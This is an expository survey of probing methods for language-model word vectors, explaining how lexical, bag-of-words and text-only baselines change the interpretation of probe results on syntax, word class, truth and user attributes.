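BERT's first contextual layer does slightly worse than an average of its own embeddings, and its top layer beats the best average by 0.12. Even random vectors reach 0.63, so the probe can learn a good deal from which words are in the sentence. But averaging is crude, because it gives distant words as much weight as adjacent ones. Some of BERT's remaining lead could come from giving more weight to relevant neighbours, which wouldn't require sentence structure.

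The study also built a stronger kind of lexical baseline. It averaged a word's contextual vectors over all the sentences in which the annotators had labelled it, which gives one fixed vector per word. Probes then had to predict all the classes a word can have. These averaged vectors reached an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for BERT's embedding layer and 0.68 for GloVe. (These scores are for whole words, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.)

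A score gap measured from the embedding layer may therefore include knowledge about the word that the upper layers supply, which would be wrongly attributed to the sentence. The choice of text may also have helped, since non-contextual vectors trained on the same Wikipedia collection scored 0.79.

However, the upper layers needed surrounding words to be useful. When BERT received a word alone, all of its layers scored about equally badly. This is compatible with Shani and colleagues' finding that deeper layers improve clusters even when the sentence is uninformative, because clusters can become clearer without giving a trained probe any more information to extract.

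Context did not help when the sentence was uninformative or when BERT's tokeniser split a rare word. For example, "glutamate" was split into "g", "##lu", "##tama" and "##te", and the probe did not detect the word's biological meaning in a sentence about brain development.

### Recovering the whole sentence tree

Identifying a few neighbouring words shouldn't be enough to recover the structure of a whole sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether word vectors encode this structure as distances. In a dependency tree, each word except the root is linked to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "the chef chopped the onion", "chef" and "onion" both depend on "chopped", so they are two links apart. The two occurrences of "the" are four links apart.

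The structural probe learns one matrix, *B*, and uses it to predict the distance between any two words from their vectors:

predicted distance = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts *B* so that the predicted distances match the true distances for every pair of words. To turn the predictions into a tree, Hewitt and Manning join all the words using the links with the smallest total predicted distance. They then count the links that also appear in the annotated tree, ignoring direction. A second probe predicts each word's depth below the root from ‖*Bh*‖², and the word with the smallest predicted depth should be the root, usually the main verb.

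The following percentages are for Wall Street Journal text.

| Source of the prediction | Correct links | Correct roots |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, embedding layer | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Untrained encoder on ELMo's embeddings | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The lexical baseline does much worse on links than joining each word to the next. One reason is that both occurrences of "the" have the same embedding, so the formula gives a distance of zero between them whatever *B* is, although the true distance is four. The same embeddings score 54.3% on roots, because a word's identity often shows that it is a verb.

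ELMo's 50.2-point gap over its embedding layer therefore overstates how much syntax it has learned. Linking each word to the next would account for 22.1 of those points, and the untrained encoder accounts for 33.0. The trained encoder beats the untrained one by only 17.2 points. Hewitt and Manning found that the untrained encoder's trees were mostly simple variations on a chain of adjacent words, while the trees from ELMo and BERT followed the annotated structure much more closely. A matrix that reduced the vectors to 64 or 128 numbers did as well as a larger one.

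### Replacing real words with invented ones

A probe that recovers a syntax tree may still rely on the meanings of words. Anyone who knows what chefs and onions are can guess which one does the chopping without analysing the grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed this help by using invented words, like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". A reader can tell that "toves" is a plural noun in "the slithy toves" without knowing what a tove is.

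One study took 1,398 test sentences from the English Web Treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the right grammatical endings, drawn from a set of 1,361. The other words and the annotated trees stayed the same. The probes, which used the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, were trained on ordinary sentences and then tested on both the original and the altered test sentences.

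Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the structural probe and a perceptron probe, which learns similar distances but is trained directly to predict the correct tree. On the invented words, the perceptron probe's share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. All three models still beat the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of fastText vectors combined with word positions.

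The structural probe was scored on how well its predicted distances matched the order of the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The majority baseline ignores the words and predicts the most common tree for a sentence of a given length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

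Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that probes use meaning to predict syntax, and that the probes' scores shouldn't support claims about syntax alone. They didn't conclude that the models lack syntax. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may have learned to use meaning because it was available, even if the vectors also contained enough grammar to make the predictions. To test this, they would have had to train the probes on invented words too, but they didn't have enough.

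Losing the meaning may not explain the whole drop. When a tokeniser split a word into pieces, the probe received only the vector for the first piece. Invented words are probably split more often than real ones, and their grammatical ending may then fall in a later piece. BERT and RoBERTa use the words on both sides, so their contextual layers can pass information about the ending back to the first piece. GPT-2 can't do this because it uses only what comes before, which may be one reason it did so badly.

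Later work has made the replacements more precise. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) matches each invented word to the original in length and letter patterns. It also shuffles the content words of each sentence, so that it can remove meaning and structure separately, and in some versions replaces a single noun, verb or adjective. The paper compares models with each other and doesn't use probes, but probing studies could use the same sentences to find out which kind of word a probe relies on.

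*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the neurons that affect a model's judgements of grammar. Many of the same neurons affected judgements of both English sentences and sentences made of invented words. Large models seem to apply some of their ordinary grammatical processing to invented words, even if a probe trained on real words performs poorly on them.

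### Changing the structure and keeping the words

Researchers can also keep real words and rearrange them. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) probes BERT and GPT-2 on sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". This has the same words as "The chef chopped the onion", so neither a lexical baseline nor a bag of words can distinguish the subject from the object. In the early layers, the vectors mostly reflected the roles the nouns would be expected to play. In the later layers, word order was crucial for nouns in unlikely roles. Average scores on ordinary text can hide the effect of word order, because the likely reading is usually the right one.

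In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large on the English Web Treebank, then tested them on ordinary text and 80,000 generated sentences. A word's predictability in context had little effect on the probes' accuracy, which suggests that they would also work on nonsensical sentences. An unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech, so this finding is compatible with the invented-word results.

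The distance between words mattered much more. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 once the two were three words apart. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe often linked "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse". It made this mistake more often when both nouns were singular or both plural, so that either could have been the subject of the verb.

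These errors support Kunz and Kuhlmann's suspicion that nearby words explain much of what probes find, but Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that the probes themselves may cause them. Most links in the probes' training text join adjacent words, so the probes may have learned to prefer such links. They still recovered far more of the structure in ordinary text than linking adjacent words did. The generated sentences come from a small vocabulary and a few patterns, some with three levels of nesting, which people rarely use and find hard to understand. These sentences can help find where a probe fails, but can't show how often it would fail in ordinary text.

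*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) used the structural probe to look for a distinction missing from its training trees. The test sentences contain an embedded clause whose verb is bare ("leave"), finite ("left") or infinitival ("to leave"). The annotated distance between the clause's subject and verb is the same in all three. The probe predicted the smallest distance in the finite clause, a larger one in the bare clause and the largest in the infinitival clause.

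The main verb could have caused these differences in distance, since different verbs take different kinds of clause. But when the researchers kept the main verb and changed only the clause, the order of the three distances stayed the same in all 13 models. The smaller distance in finite clauses is the more convincing result, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both bare and finite clauses. In infinitival clauses, "to" separates them, so the probe's bias toward nearby words could explain some of the difference.

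## Word identity inside the deeper layers

Research from 2026 shows that the word remains a large influence on its contextual vector in the deeper layers, but that part of the vector depends on the word and its use together. Subtracting a lexical baseline's score from a contextual probe's score suggests a simpler account that is only partly right, in which the vector is a part for the word plus a part for its context. On that account, "walk" contributes the same thing to its vector as a noun and as a verb, and the sentence supplies the rest.

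### "Walk" as a noun and as a verb

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, took words that occur in two grammatical classes and averaged each word's vectors separately for each class. One average covers the uses of "walk" as a noun and another its uses as a verb. They then divided each average into four parts:

*M*[*i*, *c*] = μ + α(*i*) + β(*c*) + γ(*i*, *c*)

Here *M*[*i*, *c*] is the average vector of word *i* in class *c*, and μ is the average over all words and classes. The word effect α(*i*) is the word's average minus μ, and the class effect β(*c*) is the class's average minus μ. The interaction γ(*i*, *c*) is what remains of *M*[*i*, *c*] after subtracting μ and both effects, such as a feature of "walk" as a verb that follows neither from the word nor from verbs in general.

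The arithmetic is easier to follow with invented single numbers in place of vectors:

| | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| plan | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The overall average is 5. "Walk" averages 2 above that, and so do verbs, so adding the two effects predicts 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 10, which leaves an interaction of 1. Going from noun to verb raises "walk" by 6 and "plan" by 2, whereas without an interaction it would raise both by 4.

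Real averages also contain noise. A typical word in the study occurs only 15 to 19 times in each class, so its average still reflects those particular sentences, and the interaction, being a remainder, would absorb the noise. Houghton and colleagues therefore divided the occurrences at random into two halves and estimated the interaction from each. If the halves give γ + *e*₁ and γ + *e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are errors, the dot product of the two estimates is:

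(γ + *e*₁) · (γ + *e*₂) = γ · γ + γ · *e*₂ + *e*₁ · γ + *e*₁ · *e*₂

The errors come from different sentences, so the last three terms average to zero and leave the squared length of the true interaction. Houghton and colleagues repeated the split 200 times and counted a component as present if its 95% interval excluded zero. They tested the method on vectors they had built. An interaction that made up 10% of the combined squared length of the three components was estimated at 10.1%. When there was no interaction, the method detected one about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

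### An interaction that nobody planted

Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages with 60 word forms, four classes and 400 contexts. They set how strongly the word, the class, their interaction and the context affected the next token. In some languages the interaction had no effect, yet networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, still formed an interaction between word and class. The method detected it in 45% of these runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

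Suppose that one word adds −1 to a unit, another adds 1, and being a verb adds 2. Before ReLU, the step from noun to verb raises the unit's value by 2 for both words. After ReLU, the value rises from 0 to 1 for the first word and from 1 to 3 for the second. The same step therefore has a different effect on each word, which can't happen in a linear network.

The unplanted interactions were tiny, with a median of about 0.6% of the combined squared length in the widest networks. Even so, an interaction in a language model doesn't by itself show that the model has learned something specific to one word.

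### Six pretrained models

To study real language, Houghton and colleagues used three Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and three OPT-BabyLM models, trained repeatedly on 100 million words of the kind of text available to children. They found 78 word forms that occurred at least ten times each as a noun and as a verb, and 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times each as a subject and as an object. The table shows each component's percentage share of the combined squared length at the deepest layer.

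| Model | Noun or verb: word | Class | Interaction | Subject or object: word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 83.2 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 90.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0 | 6.4 | 12.6 | 89.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 89.4 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8 | 7.7 | 23.5 | 82.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.6 | 9.5 | 24.8 | 83.8 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
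| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0 | 8.4 | 24.6 | 82.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

At the embedding layer, the interaction between word and class is below 1% in every model, because a word has the same vector there whatever its class. Both the interaction and the class effect grow with depth. For nouns and verbs, the interaction ends up between 1.4 and 3 times as large as the class effect, so the way the vector for "walk" changes when it is used as a verb is mostly specific to that word.

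These shares exclude everything specific to a single sentence. In the full vectors of individual occurrences, the word accounts for 19% to 38% of the variation, the class for 1% to 3% and the interaction for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% comes from the particular context.

Houghton and colleagues suggest that the interaction is larger for part of speech than for grammatical role because part of speech is more closely tied to individual words. Differences in meaning could also contribute. "Train" is a vehicle as a noun and usually means "teach" as a verb, but a noun rarely changes meaning between subject and object.

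Splitting the data doesn't remove contexts that recur in both halves, such as "a" before "walk" as a noun. To account for these contexts, Houghton and colleagues predicted each word's vector from the vector of the word before it, using one rule for all words. The prediction explained only 8% to 21% of the interaction at the deepest layer. The rest must come from processing that varies by word, though it may still use the context. They didn't measure untrained versions of the models, so we don't know how much of the interaction the architecture would produce without training.

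Houghton and colleagues also probed for class information outside the shared class effect. They removed the direction that separates the two classes on average, then trained a probe on one word at a time so that word identity couldn't help. In the larger BabyLM and Pythia models, the probes still told nouns from verbs with 90% and 94% accuracy, and subjects from objects with 80% and 84%, where chance is 50%. They conclude that the interaction contains class information. But the probes received the vectors of individual occurrences, which include a good deal of sentence context, so the probes may also have relied on the phrases each word tends to appear in.

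### What the score gap contains

The embedding layer has almost no interaction, so any help from the interaction counts toward context in a score gap. In the example above, the verb "walk" gains 6, of which 4 is the average gain for verbs and 2 depends on the word being "walk". Those 2 points require the sentence, but the same sentence would not produce them with "plan". The score gap therefore doesn't measure a part of the vector that comes from context alone. Conditional probing doesn't isolate such a part either, because its gains also include information that needs both the word and the sentence.

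Most English words are rarely used as both noun and verb, so the 78 words are not typical of the vocabulary. But the part-of-speech gap depends on ambiguous words like these, because an unambiguous word can be tagged without context.

Removing the word's directions from the vector wouldn't isolate the effect of context either. The word and class effects are almost perpendicular, with less than 1% of the word effect lying along the class direction. But between 7% and 24% of the interaction lies in the space they span, at least 3.5 times the share expected by chance. Deleting that space would also delete some of the interaction.

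In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) removed either the word or the context before the model computed the vector, then trained a new probe. The probe had to recognise relations between nouns in different sentences, for example that "bird" names a broader category than "robin". To hide the word, they masked it or, in a left-to-right model, used the vector of the preceding token. To remove the context, they altered attention, the mechanism that passes information between words, so that each word received information only from itself or equally from all words. The table shows results for the broader-category relation, as the probe's F1 minus the F1 of a probe on random vectors.

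| Model | Full vector | Loss without the word | Loss without the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fills in masked words | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| LLaDA, a diffusion model | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, left to right | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The word matters more in the left-to-right model, and the context matters more in the two models that use both sides of the word. Each loss is an average. The loss without the word, for instance, covers cases with and without the correct context. If the effects of word and context were additive, hiding the word would cause the same loss in all of these cases, but we can't tell from the averages whether it did.

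Context could also lower a model's score. When the relation was indirect, as between "robin" and "animal", removing the context raised LLaMA's score by 0.07. For opposites, the non-contextual fastText vectors scored 0.16, slightly ahead of LLaMA (0.15) and well ahead of the other two models.

### Averaging a word's vectors over many uses

A lexical baseline can also come from the deeper layers. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) describes two ways to get one vector per word from a contextual model. Giving the model the word alone works very badly, so researchers usually combine the word's vectors from many sentences. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) did this at every layer of BERT for 28,807 vocabulary entries.

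In Houghton and colleagues' notation, the average over all of a word's uses is approximately:

average(*i*) = μ + α(*i*) + Σ *p*(*c* | *i*) [β(*c*) + γ(*i*, *c*)]

where *p*(*c* | *i*) is the share of the word's uses that fall in class *c*. Averaging removes the individual sentence but preserves how the word is normally used. If "walk" is a verb in 80% of its uses, the verb terms count four times as much as the noun terms.

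This baseline will often score higher than the embedding layer because the deeper layers contain knowledge about words that the input vectors lack. This is clearest for long words. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) predicts a language model's vectors from brain recordings, and it uses the vector of a word's last piece to represent the whole word. Llama 3.1's tokeniser splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew", so at the embedding layer "corkscrew" has the vector for "crew". Deeper layers can combine the pieces. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave models text split into single characters and still recovered between 51.1% and 96.8% of the usual tokens from the models' internal vectors, depending on the model and dataset.

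The averages can also contain more about meaning, as they did in the semantic class study described earlier. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reduced each word's contextual vectors to one by taking their first principal component, the direction that captures the most variation. The resulting vectors beat GloVe and fastText on most benchmarks, and the best came from BERT's first layer. Yet on average, a word's single vector explained less than 5% of the variation in its own contextual vectors. Houghton and colleagues' figure of 19% to 38% is higher partly because it also counts differences between words.

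The averages include this general knowledge about the word, so a probe's gain over them is a closer measure of what the particular sentence adds than its gain over the embedding layer. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) leaves out the embedding layer when it compares word vectors, because that layer mainly reflects the surface identity of words.

Averages work less well as a baseline for rare words. If a word occurs only once in the text, its average is the same as its contextual vector, so the baseline includes the sentence context and the gap between them disappears. Researchers can avoid this by averaging over separate text with many uses of each word. The embedding layer may still score higher when the task depends on the exact word, as control tasks do, because word identity can be harder to read from deeper layers.

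### How readable the input word remains

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tested how accurately a linear probe could identify a token from its vector at each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. The probe transformed the vector and compared the result with every entry in the model's embedding layer. Accuracy was high in the first layers and lowest around the middle. It then partly recovered before falling again near the end, where the vectors increasingly reflect what the model is trained to produce.

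Shared words still affected the vectors even where the probe had trouble identifying the token. The paper compared sentences like "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" with a paraphrase and with a version that replaced "inside" with "outside". A layer passed if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the vector for the altered sentence. Failures occurred at every depth and were most common in the middle layers. Those layers also did poorly on several tests of meaning, so weak information about meaning may explain some of the failures.

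*Model Internal Sleuthing* instead tried to recover a word's base form, such as "walk" from "walked", in 25 models. In English, linear probes were 80% to 100% accurate in the early layers and less accurate with depth. In Turkish, average accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Probes for inflection, such as past tense or plural, remained about 90% accurate or better at most depths in every language except Turkish, where accuracy was slightly lower. Base forms are harder to predict because there are far more of them, and the probes made most of their errors on rare ones. Training also seems to affect the result, since in two models with saved versions from different stages of training, accuracy on base forms was highest in the earlier versions and tended to decline afterwards.

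### Neurons that respond to a word

Word identity also complicates research on single neurons. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. They often explain this by superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to store than neurons, so each neuron represents several. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that a neuron active for both a financial bank and a river bank may be responding to the word "bank". *ICA Lens* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small in which four occurrences of "bank" start with the same vector and separate only in later layers.

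Ait Hou and Hwa tested 407 words with several meanings in nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared neuron activity for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither, and calculated:

*R* = (overlap with only the word shared − overlap with only the meaning shared) / (overlap with both shared − overlap with neither shared)

If sharing a word adds *w* to the overlap and sharing a meaning adds *m*, then *R* = (*w* − *m*) / (*w* + *m*). In GPT-2, *R* fell from 0.735 in the first Transformer layer to 0.290 in the last. Sharing a word therefore added about 6.5 times as much overlap as sharing a meaning in the first layer, and about 1.8 times as much in the last. *R* stayed above zero at every layer of all nine models.

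As a lexical baseline, they calculated *R* from the token embeddings alone, which gave 0.713 for GPT-2. They conclude that the model amplifies the effect of the word beyond what it inherits from the embeddings. The numbers support this only for the first Transformer layer of the left-to-right models. In GPT-2, *R* dropped to 0.629 by the second layer, and BERT was below its baseline from the start (0.662 against 0.778). The deeper layers mostly reduce the effect of the word without removing it.

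Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for sense-selective neurons, whose average activity differs between two meanings of a word by more than two standard deviations. These neurons made up less than 1% of the total at every layer of the four models reported in full, though their share reached 1.80% in the first layer of Pythia-1B. The true share could be even smaller, because some words had only five sentences per meaning. With that few, about 1% of neurons would pass the threshold by chance if their activity were normally distributed.

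The other neurons also contain some information about meaning, since many small differences can add up to a usable signal. Probes on random groups of GPT-2 neurons identified the right sense 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for sense-selective neurons and 41.9% for neurons that hardly distinguished the senses. In a separate test with 20 nouns, even probes on neurons that hardly distinguished the senses reached 83.6%, compared with 88.3% for all neurons.

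Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set, are meant to separate concepts that share neurons. But in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its meanings. Quadrupling the number of features hardly changed the proportion in GPT-2.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, trained part-of-speech probes on sparse autoencoder features from layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B. Accuracy was 88% on the real tags and 54% when each word type had a random tag, and they concluded that word identity plays a minor role. Their own lexical baseline is evidence against this, since a probe on the embedding layer, which has only the word, also scored 88%. A probe on the original layer 30 vectors scored 92%, so context did help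 there.

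## Text-only baselines for probes of large language models

Many recent probes predict a property of a whole text, such as whether a statement is true, from a single vector. Researchers usually take this vector from the last token, because in a left-to-right model only the last token's vector can contain information from the entire text. This makes the embedding layer a very weak baseline. The last token of a statement is often a full stop, which has the same embedding whether the statement is true or false. In a chat model, the last token before the answer is usually part of the chat template, so it is identical for every prompt. A probe on that embedding can only guess the most common label. If researchers attribute the gap between its score and a later layer's score to the model's layers, they will wrongly include everything that could be predicted from the words of the text alone.

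The choice of baseline can make a large difference. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether a passage of a few sentences expresses ambition. On Llama-3-8B's embedding layer, a probe on the last token scored close to 50%, which is chance, while a probe on the average of all the tokens' embeddings scored 87%. Probes on the last token's contextual vector reached 92%. The model's layers therefore add about 42 points over the first baseline and 5 over the second.

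Abdelwahab and colleagues liken averaging to a bag of words and argue that it fails on longer texts. They ran their probes on 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed ambition. The output of the last-token probe rose and fell with those sentences, but that of a probe on the average of everything so far did not. The running average failed because the other sentences diluted those two. A fairer baseline would average only the current sentence's embeddings, and it might have tracked the story as well as the last-token probe did.

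The most common text-only baseline is a linear classifier on word counts. Researchers usually weight the counts by TF-IDF, which makes rare words count for more:

weight = count in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

Text-only baselines often include n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words or characters. Pairs of words capture a little word order, as in "not true", and runs of characters capture spelling. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues used a bag of words as a similar baseline, and it accounted for most of ELMo's gain on relations.

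Like one-hot vectors, word counts contain nothing learned in pretraining, so a classifier that uses them is sensitive to the amount of labelled data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic language had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts and 0.836 with 500 (0.5 is guessing). Averaged embeddings include pretrained knowledge about words, so the two baselines test slightly different things. Both use every word in the text, and a probe's gap over either one measures what the model's layers add to the wording.

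### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes a standard way to report such comparisons. The 0.6 in the title is an R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe's predictions explain. Always predicting the average gives 0, and perfect predictions give 1. Garg places the probe's R² between a floor, the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. The normalised score *U* is the share of the headroom between them that the probe recovers:

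*U* = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe has an R² of 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9. *U* is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 if a word-count baseline has an R² of 0.5, and 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 0.63 if the baseline has an R² of 0.1. When accuracy replaces R² and the ceiling is 1, *U* is the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes.

Floors also differ this much in practice. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for how precisely a gene's activity can be measured. The probe's R² was much higher on one dataset than on another (0.81 and 0.57), but so was the floor (0.60 and 0.13), and *U* was nearly the same (0.57 and 0.52).

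*U* is reliable only if its floor and ceiling are estimated accurately. Researchers usually have to estimate the ceiling by training predictors on the full input, and these may perform worse than the best possible predictor. If the estimate in the first example were 0.7 instead of 0.9, *U* would double from 0.25 to 0.50. Garg therefore warns that underestimating the ceiling inflates *U*. Underestimating the floor also inflates it.

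### Four published claims

Garg re-examined four influential claims that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, the truth of a statement, and the demographics of their users. The floors came from predictors trained on simple descriptions of the input. For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg also set it to 1 for the other claims, since predicting a city's location from its name requires knowledge that the labelled examples can't supply. The values of *U* are approximate because this choice can only lower a positive *U*, and a better text classifier would raise the floor.

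The table gives R² for places, using Llama-2-70B, and accuracy for everything else.

| What the probe predicts | Source of the floor | Floor | Probe | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world places | Spelling of the name | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location, US places | Spelling of the name | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Location, New York City places | Spelling of the name | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello, black or white, linear probe | Who placed each disc | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
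| Othello, black or white, nonlinear probe | Who placed each disc | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello, mine or theirs, linear probe | Who placed each disc | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Wording | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | Wording | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | Wording | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | Wording | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

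The geography claim comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who predicted a place's coordinates from the model's vector at the end of its name. Spelling alone predicts much of the location, partly because some names include their region, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes closed most of the remaining gap to perfect prediction for the world and the United States, so the claim holds at that scale. The model evidently knows where many places are, but comparing the probes with a spelling baseline can't show whether it stores a map or a separate fact about each place.

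The claim fails for New York City, where names often contain a borough or a number. The score of 0.36 is within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller Llama-2-7B scored 0.22. Larger models may score higher because they form a spatial model of the city, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggested, or because they make better use of the same clues in the names.

For Othello, the share that a probe recovers depends on which inputs count as simple. Garg tried three baselines for the black-or-white labels. A predictor that knew only the square's position and the move number scored 0.62. Information about the last few moves raised this to 0.66, and the full record of disc placement, which was also the baseline for conditional probing, raised it to 0.80. The nonlinear probe's *U* fell from 0.72 with the first baseline to 0.45 with the third. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, *U* stayed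 above 0.9 with all three baselines, which is good evidence that the network tracks flips.

#### Truth and the wording of statements

Marks and Tegmark reported a direction in the vectors that separates true statements from false ones, even on kinds of statement the probe had not seen in training. On most of their datasets, a classifier given only the wording predicts truth little better than guessing. The exceptions are comparisons of numbers, where it scores 0.97 or higher. A statement that begins with a large number and continues "is larger than" is usually true, so the classifier can do well without comparing the two numbers.

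Wording clues rarely carry over to other kinds of statement, so transfer is a better test of a probe. A wording classifier trained on number comparisons scored at chance on Spanish–English translations, while the probes scored 0.97. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the wording classifier scored 0.50 on negated translations, and the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

Two other transfers went much worse. After training only on "larger than" statements, the wording classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same clue indicates the opposite answer. The probe on Llama-2-13B did hardly better, at 0.07, and the one on Llama-2-70B scored 0.55. When trained on cities and tested on negated cities, the two probes scored 0.75 and 0.37. In both successful transfers, the training data included statements together with their opposites, so many clues in the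 wording would have cancelled out. The claim about truth therefore holds for probes trained on such pairs, but a probe trained on one kind of statement may depend heavily on its wording.

#### Who the user is

Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's vectors, as evidence that the model represents its user internally. Each of their main probes scored within the 95% interval for the score of a classifier that counted words and characters. The classifier did as well when given only the user's messages, so the clues were in what the user wrote. This is to be expected, because the users were played by language models instructed to reflect each attribute.

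The classifier relied partly on the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained it on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, its scores fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. The published scores therefore can't establish whether the model represents its user. *U* can't settle this either, because the headroom is at most 0.08. For age, a second set of probes scored only two points below the floor, yet their *U* was −0.78.

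### When the data change

The headroom can also shrink because the data have become less informative. Garg demonstrated this with small Transformers trained to do meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of several studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance σ², the noise that comes from its limited size. The true effect also varies between studies, by an amount τ² that the network never receives. The right weight for a study is:

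weight = 1 / (σ² + τ²)

The probe predicts the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor uses only the sampling variances, while the ceiling also uses the estimates, whose spread gives some information about τ².

Garg then tested the networks on data in which sampling noise made up a median of 71% of each study's variance, compared with 31% in training. The conditional gain is what the network's vector adds to a probe that already has the sampling variances. All the predictors in this comparison are linear. The values are averages over five training runs, so they don't divide exactly.

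| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Conditional gain as a share of headroom | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The gain nearly halves because the extra noise hides τ², leaving only about half as much to recover. The network's vectors still contain the same share of what can be recovered, so the smaller gain doesn't show that they became much less informative.

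Although the score stayed flat and the information was still in the vectors, the network's own estimates of the effect became much worse on the shifted data. Before the shift, their errors were within 3% of those of an ideal method that knows τ². After it, they were more than twice the ideal.

The same experiment shows how much underestimating the ceiling can inflate *U*. For these networks, Garg could calculate the exact ceiling, which was 0.82 on the original data, compared with the linear estimate of 0.63. With the exact ceiling, *U* was 0.78 instead of 0.95, even though the probe was slightly better.

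### Ten emotions in Llama

Many studies report a text-only baseline without normalising by it. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama-3.2-3B for ten emotions, using short descriptions of situations that people had written for each emotion. For example, "A tornado came through my area last week" has the label "terrified". The table gives accuracy on 800 test descriptions.

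| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF classifier | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11, the best layer | 63.6 |

The embedding layer scores so well because Bollepally and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens at every level, except padding and the start-of-text marker. Their embedding baseline is therefore a bag of words, and it performs almost exactly as well as the TF-IDF classifier. If they had used the last token instead, the embedding baseline would probably have scored close to 10%, and layer 11 would have seemed to add more than 50 points.

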